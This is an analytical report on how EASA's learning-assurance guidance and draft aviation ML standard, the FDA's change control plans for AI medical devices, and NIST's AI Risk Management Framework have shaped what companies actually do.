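EASA received 900 comments on the draft of Issue 02 from 34 organisations, and industry supplied about half of the comments. But the starting point was already fairly settled by the time EASA began work on binding requirements. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for that work, specifies that the activities "will be based on" Issue 02, a paper that firms could lawfully ignore in March 2024.

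The result so far is NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, which EASA normally uses to consult on new requirements. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data). EASA plans to add other techniques later. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory affairs team at CAE, a training company, describes the requirements as high-level and technology-independent.

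The details are less neutral than that description suggests. EASA told Halldale that firms would have to trace their data, keep their datasets independent of each other, and follow structured processes for learning assurance. The agency will initially limit how critical an AI system may be, and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. A company that uses machine learning would recognize most of this from the concept papers.

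EASA had promised its second proposal, for particular areas of aviation, during 2026, but had not released it when Ryan reported on the rulemaking on 10 September.

### The draft industry standard

The committee writing ED-324/ARP6983 was formed in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), compared existing aviation standards with the way engineers develop machine learning and set out what a new standard would need. The committee then adopted learning assurance and a W-shaped process similar to EASA's. EASA was a member throughout, so some of the similarity may come from the committee's influence on EASA.

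According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), presented to the FAA in August 2025, the draft covers only supervised learning models whose training ends before they enter service. It does not apply above design assurance level C. It also leaves out information security and human factors, which separate groups are studying.

These limits were a compromise. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B. Our runway detector could use the standard if it only advised a pilot who could see the runway, but probably not if a wrong answer might cause the aircraft to hit the ground.

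SAE members submitted about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025. That is twice as many as EASA received on its concept paper, but it is unclear how many were serious objections rather than comments on wording. The committee planned another ballot for March 2026 and aimed to publish in June 2026. An earlier EUROCAE schedule had set publication for the end of 2025.

The standard also missed the June target. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that it was still a draft on 2 October 2026, with a new target of 31 December. EUROCAE's committee listing, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, gives June 2027 as the target for the accompanying examples and supporting information.

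Because of the delay, EASA is writing its specifications first. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried in 2025 about whether the standard would be ready in time to support its rulemaking, but it went ahead with NPA 2025-07 that November. If EASA finishes before the committee, the committee will have a strong reason to fit its text to EASA's, because firms will want a standard that EASA accepts. One of EASA's conditions for accepting the standard is that it must reflect a wide range of industry practice, which could help other methods if firms bring them to the committee.

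### The FAA's objection

The FAA has a more basic complaint. It thinks that the draft concentrates too much on how engineers develop a model and too little on the finished model that goes into the aircraft. It has described six characteristics on which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence:

- the **precision** of the model, or how closely its outputs match the expected ones;
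- its **behaviour**, both inside and outside the conditions it was designed for;
- its **expected error** in use;
- the statistical **level of confidence** in its outputs;
- its **sensitivity** to small changes in the input;
- the **completeness** of the data, or whether they cover all valid inputs.

For the runway detector, an applicant might have to show that the estimated runway position is usually within 5 metres of the true one, that a little camera noise moves the estimate by less than 1 metre, and that the network does not mistake a motorway for a runway. Careful training records would not establish any of this. But a network could pass every test because the test images were too similar to the training images, and a reviewer might discover this only from the data records.

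In practice the two approaches overlap. EASA also wants performance tests, and the file Collins Aerospace gave the FAA for its cruising altitude network included where the data came from and how the network was trained. The disagreement is about which evidence should count most. The FAA also wrote in its roadmap that one type of evidence may not suit all AI, which is a reason to avoid making any single process compulsory.

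The FAA had examined the W-shaped process closely before it raised this concern, in a joint project with Daedalean on the company's landing guidance system. Future Transport-News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance* says the project aimed to test whether the process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's certification requirements. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) adds that the project also examined whether the system could serve as a backup if GPS failed. The FAA therefore gained some of its experience of learning assurance from the company that had helped invent it, but remained unconvinced that controlling the process was enough.

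### What happened to the alternatives

**Run-time monitoring** uses a separate device to check the network during flight and switch to a conventional system if something looks wrong. This is attractive because engineers can certify the monitor and the backup with existing methods. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) bases its approach on this kind of error detection and on designs that are safer from the start.

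Suppose the runway detector gives a dangerously wrong position on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 100 of those errors. A dangerous error then goes unnoticed on one approach in 100,000, if the two fail independently. If both use the same camera, fog may make both fail at once. The aircraft also needs a backup that can take over, such as a GPS landing system or a pilot who can climb away and try again. A monitor that raises too many false alarms would make the detector useless.

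ASTM International, another standards body, published a drone standard for this approach in 2017, before EASA had proposed learning assurance. EASA included the idea in its first roadmap but gave it much less attention than learning assurance. The chapter on reducing the remaining risk from AI takes up only about two of the first concept paper's 174 pages. Cima and colleagues discuss monitors at greater length, mainly as a way to detect inputs unlike the training data. EASA therefore treats monitors as an addition to learning assurance, not a substitute for it.

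This could matter most for critical functions. Under ordinary aviation practice, a component that contributes to a catastrophic failure may sometimes need to meet only level C, if an independent component meets level A. A good monitor might therefore allow firms to use a neural network in a function where they otherwise couldn't. But EASA refuses to lower a network's level just because it is part of a larger system, so firms may have to negotiate how much credit they get for a monitor.

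**Formal verification** mathematically proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range. It avoids the main weakness of testing, which, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), is that a finite number of tests cannot cover a very large set of inputs. Reluplex, an early verification program, proved properties of experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Researchers used it to check ten properties, including how the system should respond to an aircraft directly ahead.

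Those networks were small, with about 300 neurons each, and took five numbers as input, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. A camera image of 640 by 480 pixels has more than 300,000 inputs, and verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Engineers must also specify exactly what they want to prove. They can define "an aircraft close by on the left" by distance and angle, but nobody can define a runway by the brightness of individual pixels. For image recognition, formal verification can usually prove only narrower claims, such as that a slight change in brightness will not change the network's answer.

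Formal methods have become a tool within learning assurance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring them as one way to meet its objectives. An applicant could use a proof to show robustness at steps 5 and 7 of the W-shaped process, but would still have to account for its data.

An **assurance case** is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The argument can differ from product to product, so one company might rely mainly on a monitor and another on millions of test images. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, appeared in 2020. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building assurance cases for machine learning.

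The aviation committee drew on both, but built its standard around fixed processes and objectives. This makes some sense for a certification agency, because reviewers can compare applicants against the same list. A free-form argument gives the firm more choice, but it takes longer to assess and depends more on the reviewer's judgement.

The FAA and NASA's Overarching Properties approach also relies on the applicant's argument. It would let a firm choose its evidence, which would fit the FAA's view that different kinds of AI may need different kinds of evidence. However, no industry standard for machine learning appears to have come from it. An applicant who chose this route would have to work out with the FAA what evidence was sufficient, and would have few earlier cases to follow.

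### How strong is the case for lock-in?

Learning assurance is gaining from increasing returns. The MLEAP project was meant to find concrete means of compliance for it. EASA managed the contract, and the researchers came from Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory and the software company Numalis. They organised at least some of their tasks by the steps of the W-shaped process. Any tool they produced would make learning assurance cheaper for the next applicant, but would do less for a firm that wanted to rely mainly on a monitor.

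Other researchers have followed. A 2021 NASA presentation grouped the agency's verification tools under EASA's headings, including learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, centres its framework on learning assurance. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes a design for a chip that runs neural networks. The chip's developers took the draft standard into account before its committee had finished it, because they expected regulators to accept it as a means of compliance.

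It is harder to show that learning assurance is in this position because of an early choice by EASA rather than the nature of the problem. A network's behaviour depends on its data and training, so almost any method would have to examine both. Cima and colleagues point out that the DEEL project published compatible findings a year after the first CoDANN report. But they also list DEEL's paper among those that cited the report, so the two groups did not reach their conclusions independently. The AVSI study is better evidence because its engineers raised the same questions too early for CoDANN to have had much influence. However, David Redman, who led the AVSI report, is now the document editor of the joint standard. AVSI's questions also did not necessarily lead to a W-shaped answer.

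Most firms could still switch to another assurance method fairly cheaply. No product had been publicly confirmed as approved by EASA by September 2026, and the industry standard remains unpublished. Switching would cost more for firms whose certification projects already use objectives from the concept papers, because they have organised their records and tests to match. EASA probably has the most to lose from a change, because it has spent more than seven years on the current method.

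There is no documented case of a firm giving up a better method because EASA preferred learning assurance. Such cases may exist, since companies seldom publicise abandoned designs. But each alternative has serious gaps of its own. A monitor needs a backup, proofs do not yet scale to the tasks that make neural networks attractive, and an assurance case still needs evidence about the data. A firm might well combine them with learning assurance even if EASA had never expressed a preference.

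A shared method can also save suppliers money. If a supplier sells the same camera system to five aircraft makers and each wants different evidence that costs 10 to produce, the supplier pays 50. If all five accept the same records, it pays 10 plus the cost of adapting them to each aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common process between Europe and the United States, duplicated work could make machine learning too expensive to use in aircraft. Their employers would benefit from a single process, so they are not neutral, but the saving is plausible. An alternative method would have to be considerably better to justify losing that saving.

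The W-shaped process is also quite flexible about tools. For example, it requires engineers to verify the trained network but lets them use statistical tests, formal proofs or both. It is less flexible about the kind of AI, because it was designed for a model that learns from a fixed set of labelled examples and then stops learning.

Reinforcement learning fits this pattern poorly. The system learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward when it does well, so there may be no fixed dataset to check. Engineers would instead have to show that the simulator was realistic, that it covered enough situations, and that the reward did not encourage dangerous shortcuts. Symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules, may involve no training.

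EASA's addition of both to Proposed Issue 03 is therefore the best evidence that it is not locked in to one method. EASA described the draft as broadening its guidance to further techniques, and it has shown that it will revise the framework when the technology requires it. But the revision is still a draft, and EASA is extending its existing framework rather than comparing it with an alternative. The industry committee is also extending existing work. Its planned report on reinforcement learning, due in June 2027, is a "gap analysis" for ED-324/ARP6983, so it will start from that standard and identify what is missing.

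Learning assurance has a strong early lead, but the evidence does not yet show lock-in. It will be much harder to displace once EASA accepts the joint standard and firms have certified products with it. A manufacturer that preferred another method would then have to prove that method at its own expense while competitors followed the published one.

If the FAA accepts the standard as it stands, a firm with a different method would face the same disadvantage in both the United States and Europe. If the FAA continues to require separate evidence about the finished model, firms will have to pay for two kinds of assurance, but engineers and reviewers will keep gaining experience with a second approach.

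## Did the FDA's AI plans change what device makers do?

The FDA's plans led some device makers to adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), a way of managing changes to their AI that the agency first proposed in 2019, but most have not used them. Only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 came with one. Public summaries of AI devices became slightly more informative after the agency issued machine-learning principles in 2021, though the principles may not be the reason. Both changes look small for an industry that needs the FDA's approval and, according to Parrillo's interviewees, follows even its drafts.

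### From discussion paper to statute

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If the company later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. This requirement is awkward for machine learning, because a company may want to retrain its model whenever it has enough new data. *AEGIS* notes that companies generally lock the model before sale, so that it does not keep learning in use.

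In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA suggested reviewing planned changes to a device together with the original application. It issued final guidance more than five years later.

| Date | Step | Content |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Discussion paper | Proposed PCCPs and asked the public 18 questions |
| January 2021 | Action plan | Promised draft guidance on PCCPs |
| October 2021 | Good Machine Learning Practice | Ten principles, issued with the Canadian and British regulators |
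| December 2022 | Statute | Gave the FDA explicit power to authorise PCCPs |
| April 2023 | Draft guidance for AI devices | Recommended what a plan should contain |
| December 2024 | Final guidance for AI devices | Confirmed and expanded the recommendations |
| August 2025 | Updated final guidance | Replaced the December 2024 version |

According to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the action plan also covered good machine learning practice, transparency towards users, ways to reduce bias, and pilot projects to monitor devices in use. Unlike the statute, the plan is not binding.

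### How a change control plan works

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

1. The **description of modifications** lists the changes the company intends to make, and whether they will apply to every device or only at certain hospitals.
2. The **modification protocol** explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the scores that a new version must achieve.
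3. The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the listed changes without applying again, provided it follows the protocol.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the maker can retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the new version detects instability almost as well as the original. Suppose the original catches 90% of episodes and the plan allows a loss of at most two percentage points. If the new version also catches 90% in testing, the company needs about 865 recorded episodes for a 95% confidence interval to stay above 88%. A company that passes this test and significantly reduces false alarms can release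 the update.

But the company might notice that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. It would need a new application to sell the software for that purpose, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

Even a change listed in the plan needs a new review if the company departs from its protocol. In another FDA example, a maker of ventilator software has to apply again because it must judge the model's answers against a different reference standard from the one in its plan. Plans are optional, but in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), two lawyers warn that a company that fails to follow an authorised plan may be selling an "adulterated" or "misbranded" device, which is illegal.

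*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets, and the developers checked that the update performed no worse for subgroups of patients.

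Fibresolve's plan uses the terms "SaMD Pre-Specifications" and "Algorithm Change Protocol", which the FDA introduced in its 2019 discussion paper and later replaced. The application number indicates that the company filed in 2022, before the draft guidance came out. The company therefore probably started from the discussion paper, which would make this an unusually clear case of a firm acting on a non-binding document. But it may have added or rewritten the plan during the FDA's review.

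### How many companies have used one?

The best count comes from Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*. They searched FDA databases and found authorised plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The first plan was authorised in the third quarter of 2023. Ariel Stern, one of the co-authors, also wrote the study of approval times discussed earlier.

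The percentage is slightly too low as a measure of interest, because it includes devices that the FDA authorised before anyone could have read the draft guidance. If authorisations were spread evenly over the three years, removing the first six months would raise the figure to about 6.5%. A more serious problem is that some companies never intend to retrain their models, so they have no use for a plan. The number of companies that applied for a change they could have foreseen would be more informative, but there is no published count.

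The 43 PCCPs are still good evidence that the FDA influenced some companies. Many firms would have tested their models or documented their data anyway, but they could not have obtained a PCCP if the FDA had not invented it. Congress deserves some of the credit, though, because every PCCP in the sample came after the 2022 statute.

Companies obtained authorised plans before the FDA finished its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* cites Brendan O'Leary, a consultant and former FDA official, who had found about three dozen such plans by August 2024. The companies included Medtronic, Abbott and Becton Dickinson. Becton Dickinson's chief regulatory officer had told Parrillo that he generally followed drafts. Beacon Biosignals, which makes software for analysing sleep, obtained its first plan in December 2023, eight months after the FDA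 published its draft guidance.

It is unclear whether use of these plans is still rising. O'Leary found a marked increase in 2024, but he counted plans for all kinds of device, while Dabek and colleagues counted only those for AI devices. If half of the plans O'Leary counted were for AI devices, makers had added about 25 more AI plans by the end of 2025, but if nearly all of them were, growth had almost stopped.

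Dabek and colleagues also checked what the public description of each plan included. About 90% had a list of modifications, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. All four appeared in 72% of the descriptions. An element missing from a description may still have been in the plan that the FDA reviewed.

Of the plans that explained how the company would notify users, 70% included changes to labels or instructions, and a third included messages in the software. A hospital that rarely rereads the instructions could therefore miss an update, although just over half of these companies planned to use more than one method.

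### Why most companies have not

A plan makes the first application more expensive and saves money only if the company later makes the changes it listed. Suppose a plan costs 6 to prepare and each later application costs 4. A company certain to make two listed changes saves 8 on later applications, so the plan is worthwhile. If each change has only a 60% chance of going ahead as described, the expected saving falls to 4.8, which is less than the plan costs.

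Many companies seem to be in the second position. Ashkon Rasooli, who runs a medical device consultancy, told MedTech Dive that companies often plan only their next release. The head of a compliance software firm said companies are also unused to frequent updates. The FDA makes the calculation harder by excluding any change to a device's intended use, so a company cannot use a plan to move into a new market.

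The FDA also wants a great deal of detail. Its guidance includes several pages of questions, such as how a company will keep test data away from its developers and when it will withdraw a faulty update. Rasooli said the agency's main complaint to him was a lack of detail. Alexander Chan of Beacon Biosignals gave other developers similar advice after getting two plans authorised. His company had to show how it would test each update and why its data represented real patients.

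Joshua Oyster, a lawyer who advises device makers, doubted in October 2024 that the plans would save time. The FDA encourages companies to discuss a plan with its staff before they apply, and Oyster pointed out that this adds a step to a process meant to remove one. He also worried about draft guidance on PCCPs for all types of device, in which the FDA said a plan should cover only a "limited number" of changes. He told Medtech Insight that reviewers might interpret this differently, which would make some companies "a little bit skittish". In November 2024, BioWorld described the wider industry as dismayed by the draft's limits (McCarty, *Industry dismayed by limits in FDA's draft guidance for PCCPs*).

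Oyster expected many companies to wait until competitors had shown that the plans worked. This fits the earlier finding that companies benefit when a rival goes first, but companies can end up waiting permanently. He compared PCCPs with a programme that lets companies send 510(k) applications to accredited private reviewers instead of the FDA. The programme's share of applications peaked at 9.3% in 2008 and fell to 2.4% in 2020. One suspected reason was that the private reviews were often so poor that the FDA had to repeat them.

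Inexperience is probably not the main obstacle to obtaining a plan. Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that the barriers remained "unidentified". Lawyers and consultants have offered plausible explanations, but nobody has tested them by surveying companies that decided against a plan.

### Did the 2021 principles make companies more open?

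The ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice are much less specific than the guidance on PCCPs. Two of them are to keep training and test data separate and to consider how well people and the AI perform together. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* says that developers generally adopt the principles, but that they are not presented as firm requirements. *AI in imaging* adds that a company cannot always tell how to demonstrate compliance. The FDA later recognised a more detailed document that companies can follow to manage the risks of machine learning.

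Researchers have tested one possible effect of the principles by reading 1,012 public summaries of AI devices that the FDA authorised up to December 2024. They scored each summary out of 17 for what it disclosed about the model's development and performance, and the average was 3.3. Nearly half of the devices had no reported clinical study, and over half had no reported measure of performance.

Scores were 0.88 points higher after the FDA issued the principles (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23), so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But it was small, at about 5% of the scale. The average over the whole period was 3.3, so the average after 2021 was probably no higher than about 4.2.

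A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the principles caused the rise, because it has no group of companies that the principles did not reach. Disclosure may already have been improving. If the typical device dated from 2018 in the earlier group and from 2023 in the later one, a steady improvement of 0.18 points a year would produce almost the same rise.

Other FDA actions could also have raised the scores. The agency held a public workshop on the transparency of AI devices on 14 October 2021, the same month it issued the principles. Its draft guidance on PCCPs and the 2022 statute also fell in the later period. The mix of products may have changed, and reviewers may have begun to ask for fuller summaries without mentioning the principles.

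The comparison could also hide a real effect because companies had already designed and tested many of the devices that the FDA authorised soon after October 2021, and so had little chance to respond. A stronger study would compare AI devices with ordinary medical software over the same years. If summaries improved only for the AI devices, the FDA's AI documents would be a more convincing explanation.

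Public summaries are also a poor guide to what companies do. A company could follow every principle and publish almost nothing about it. Its application to the FDA normally contains far more test data than the summary, partly because the application includes trade secrets. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* acknowledges that the summaries may lack information that some readers need. A low score therefore shows that outsiders know little about a device, though the FDA may have seen more.

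The public summaries of AI devices may leave out much of what companies tell the FDA about patients. In a separate review of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, about 95% of the summaries gave no demographic details. Yet Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, said in 2026 that companies must train their algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients, MedTech Dive reported. To enforce this, a reviewer would need to see details that are not public.

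### Few companies test whether patients do better

An AI tool can recognise a disease accurately without improving anyone's health, for example if doctors ignore its warnings or would have found the disease anyway. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for evidence that AI devices benefit patients, covering every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

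Only 34 devices could be linked to registered trials. Twelve had posted results, and 12 had results published in a peer-reviewed journal. Only three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute for those outcomes.

The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's public summaries and used automated searches for published research, so they may have missed trials that the company did not mention or papers that used another name for the product. The overall percentage is also a poor guide to any particular type of device. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials, while 12 of the 126 devices for the heart and circulation had a registered trial. Some radiology devices, such as a tool that makes a scan less grainy, may not need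 a study of survival.

The result is weak evidence about the FDA's AI plans, because the agency did not require outcome trials for 510(k) clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that FDA guidance recommends but does not require such trials for some high-risk technologies. They also did not compare devices from before and after a particular document, so the figure cannot show whether any FDA document had an effect.

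It does show that companies do little when neither the regulator nor the market requires more. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward start-ups for obtaining FDA clearance and that insurers may pay for cleared devices without evidence of better outcomes. A trial is expensive and might show that the product does not help. An FDA recommendation would have to outweigh these incentives to change what companies do.

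### The pre-certification pilot

The FDA also signalled another method, its Software Pre-Certification Program, but never adopted it. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, the agency launched a pilot under a 2017 digital health plan, meant to speed up reviews for developers that could demonstrate "organizational excellence". The FDA would first assess how a company designed, tested and monitored its software. A company that passed could sell lower-risk products after a shorter review, or with no review.

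Nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung, Roche and Johnson & Johnson, took part in the pilot. They showed FDA staff how they worked and helped the agency develop ways to measure a software company's quality. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that it would need new legislation to run the programme properly. None of the nine received a certificate that could replace the ordinary reviews of its products.

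Some of the pilot work survived in another form. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* describes the 2021 action plan as an evolution of the pilot, which had also followed products through their whole life. Apple later obtained a PCCP for watch software that looks for irregular heart rhythms. Its experience in the pilot may have helped, but there is no direct evidence of this. Participants that improved their monitoring for the pilot could also continue to benefit from those improvements. The companies do not appear to have published what they spent, so their losses cannot be determined.

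By 2019 the FDA had proposed two ways to regulate software that changes often: certifying the company and approving changes in advance. Congress authorised the second three months after the FDA gave up on the first. A device maker in 2019 could not easily have predicted this. In the earlier model of investment, m, the chance that early work will fit the eventual rule, could have been quite low for either method.

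Most device makers lost nothing when the pilot ended because they had not joined it. The participants were mostly large companies that could afford an experiment, and they gained a chance to influence the FDA. A small company that had reorganised itself to qualify for certification would have fared worse.

### Does pre-approval make firms follow guidance?

Parrillo's interviews suggested that device makers would respond quickly to draft guidance and more weakly to requests about what happens after a device goes on sale. The early PCCPs support the first part, since dozens of companies acted on a draft. The 5.4% figure seems at first to contradict it.

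Separating the different requests largely resolves the contradiction. A company that wants approval must satisfy reviewers about its product, but the FDA will not reject a device because it has no PCCP. The plan is a shortcut that a company can decline without causing ill will. Publishing more information is also mostly voluntary, as the table shows.

| Subject | What the company must show reviewers | What the public record shows |
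|---|---|---|
| Later changes | A full plan, but only if it wants to avoid new applications | 72% of descriptions covered all four recommended elements |
| Performance | Enough evidence to meet the legal standard for clearance or approval | Over half of summaries gave no measure of performance |
| Patients in the data | That the data reflect the intended patients | About 95% of summaries in one review gave no demographic details |
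| Effect on patients' health | Often nothing, if the device resembles an earlier one | Studies of patient outcomes for three of 1,357 devices |

Pre-approval gives the FDA the most influence over the evidence in companies' confidential applications (the middle column). The FDA's AI documents may have changed that evidence a great deal. Companies might now keep test data more carefully separated from training data, or test their models on a wider range of patients, because they expect reviewers to ask about these things. Nobody outside the FDA can check this without access to the applications. The available studies mostly measure the right-hand column, where Parrillo's findings suggest the response would be weak.

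None of the studies measured spending. Beacon Biosignals clearly put work into its plans, but MedTech Dive reported that it wanted to keep retraining its models so they would work well for different groups of patients and keep up with changes in medical practice. It would have needed much of the same data and testing for that anyway. A PCCP could even reduce what a company spends on regulation, which is one of its attractions. The company might spend the savings on more testing or keep them.

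### New plans in 2026

The FDA has started the same process again for generative AI, which produces new text or images instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. In August 2026, it announced a discussion paper that asked how it should assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposed approach as "competency-based".

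Companies responded within weeks, at least through their lobbyists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, but warned that a badly designed framework could discourage investment. This is a lobbying position rather than a measurement, but it suggests that companies expect the FDA's paper to affect what they can sell. The Chamber had discussed AI in healthcare with FDA officials and business leaders in July, a month before the paper appeared, so some companies probably knew what the agency was thinking.

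The FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The final guidance covers how companies should deal with bias and monitor performance after sale. It has been a draft since January 2025, and the FDA had put it on its second-tier list for the previous year.

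PCCPs may become more attractive if companies can use them in more countries, because a company could spread the expense of preparing a plan over several markets. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised advice on how other agencies could adopt PCCPs. Each regulator would still decide whether to accept a company's plan.

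In 2026 the FDA also revised its guidance on software that helps doctors make decisions, which could reduce its influence over some products. The law does not treat some of this software as a medical device. *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) explains that under the 2022 version, software could escape regulation only if it gave doctors a list of options. The FDA has now relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. Makers of such products may no longer need FDA approval, so changes in their spending on testing could help show how much of that spending had depended on the FDA.

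## Has the NIST framework changed what AI companies do about safety?

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has led at least some companies to rewrite their AI policies, question their suppliers and decide who is responsible for AI. There is much less evidence that it has led to more testing or safer products. Developers of the most capable models have mostly built their safety policies around dangerous capabilities, an approach that came from companies and researchers rather than NIST. Several published these policies only just before a deadline they had agreed with governments.

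### How the framework works

In the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2021, Congress told NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. According to *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency asked for comments in July 2021, held a workshop that October, and published a concept paper in December and a first draft in March 2022. When it released the concept paper, NIST (2021) hoped to finish in early 2023, and it published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. EASA and the FDA took longer over their guidance, but NIST had an easier task because it did not have to decide what evidence it would accept.

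Companies could influence the framework throughout its drafting. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) mentions three workshops, public comments on two drafts and many small meetings. A company whose practices match the framework today may therefore have had those practices before 2023.

The framework contains 72 outcomes that a company can aim for, grouped under four functions. The table applies them to an invented company that uses AI to rank job applicants.

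| Function | Outcomes | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Set policies, responsibilities and training | Managers decide who can stop the software's release |
| Map | 18 | Describe the system's purpose, users and possible harms | Staff note that the model learned from past hiring decisions, which may have been biased |
| Measure | 22 | Test the system and track its risks | Staff compare how often it rejects equally qualified men and women |
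| Manage | 13 | Decide what to do about the risks | The company corrects the model, limits its use or withdraws it |

Most companies would set up governance first, then map, measure and manage the risks of each system, and repeat the work when the system or its use changes. NIST did not intend these steps as a checklist.

### No thresholds and no required tests

If no law or industry rule sets a limit on risk, NIST says each company should define a reasonable one itself. Suppose the software in the example wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants. A company with a limit of 2% should fix it before using it, but a competitor with a limit of 10% can use it as is and still follow the framework.

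NIST also requires no particular tests. It acknowledged in 2023 that experts did not agree on reliable ways to measure AI risks, and warned that people could oversimplify or game the measurements. NIST says a company should document any risk it cannot measure. That record may warn a customer or a later reviewer, but the company can write it without reducing the risk.

These gaps weaken the case for expensive early testing, because a firm cannot tell from the framework which tests a future regulator would accept. Cheap work, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems, is a less risky investment.

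NIST also postponed assessing whether the framework works. It planned to develop evaluation methods with companies and researchers, and meanwhile encouraged users to check whether they had become better at managing risk. Researchers who want to measure the framework's effect now have to reconstruct what companies were doing before January 2023.

### How Workday used it

Workday sells personnel and finance software to more than 10,000 organisations. It both develops AI and buys it from others. Workday's *Using the AI Risk Management Framework* describes roughly these steps:

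1. The privacy and data engineering team compared the framework with the controls Workday already had and looked for weaknesses.
2. Staff from several departments wrote new AI guidelines and changed how the company rates the risk of each product.
3. The product, legal, privacy and AI teams wrote down who was responsible for what.
4. The company created a questionnaire for assessing AI tools that it buys from other developers.

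Workday also set up an advisory board of senior executives to consider difficult cases, and clarified separate reporting lines for AI developers and the teams that oversee them. The separation could matter because a reviewer who reports to the manager launching a product has a reason to approve it.

This is safety investment, since it took staff time and changed how the company makes decisions. But Workday gives no figures for spending, tests or incidents, and mentions no product that it changed or cancelled as a result. NIST publishes the account without vouching for it. Workday is also an unusually keen user. It took part in every stage of the drafting and already used NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks, so it might have made some of the changes anyway.

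Workday later brought in the security company Coalfire to evaluate its AI processes against the framework. An outside evaluation is better evidence of commitment than a new policy because another organisation examines the work. However, an assessor can confirm that a company follows its own process without confirming that its limits are strict enough.

Customers seem to have been an important reason for Workday to follow the NIST framework. Workday uses it to show them how rigorous its AI governance is. Because they can buy from someone else, Workday has a commercial reason to follow the framework even though NIST cannot enforce it.

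### Later profiles and drafts

NIST has since added profiles, which apply the framework to a particular industry or technology. Its profile for generative AI, released in July 2024, covers 12 risks, from false statements to help with making weapons, and suggests just over 200 actions. Companies can still choose the actions that suit their goals and priorities, according to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

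In January 2025, NIST issued a second draft of separate guidance on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. This guidance is closer than the framework to the leading developers' own policies because it covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes a later draft profile that was open for comment until January 2026 and was flexible enough for both experienced companies and beginners. In April 2026, Sheh and Stanley's *Concept Note* proposed a profile for AI in critical infrastructure. Many infrastructure operators already have a regulator, so they may take this profile more seriously than a software company would.

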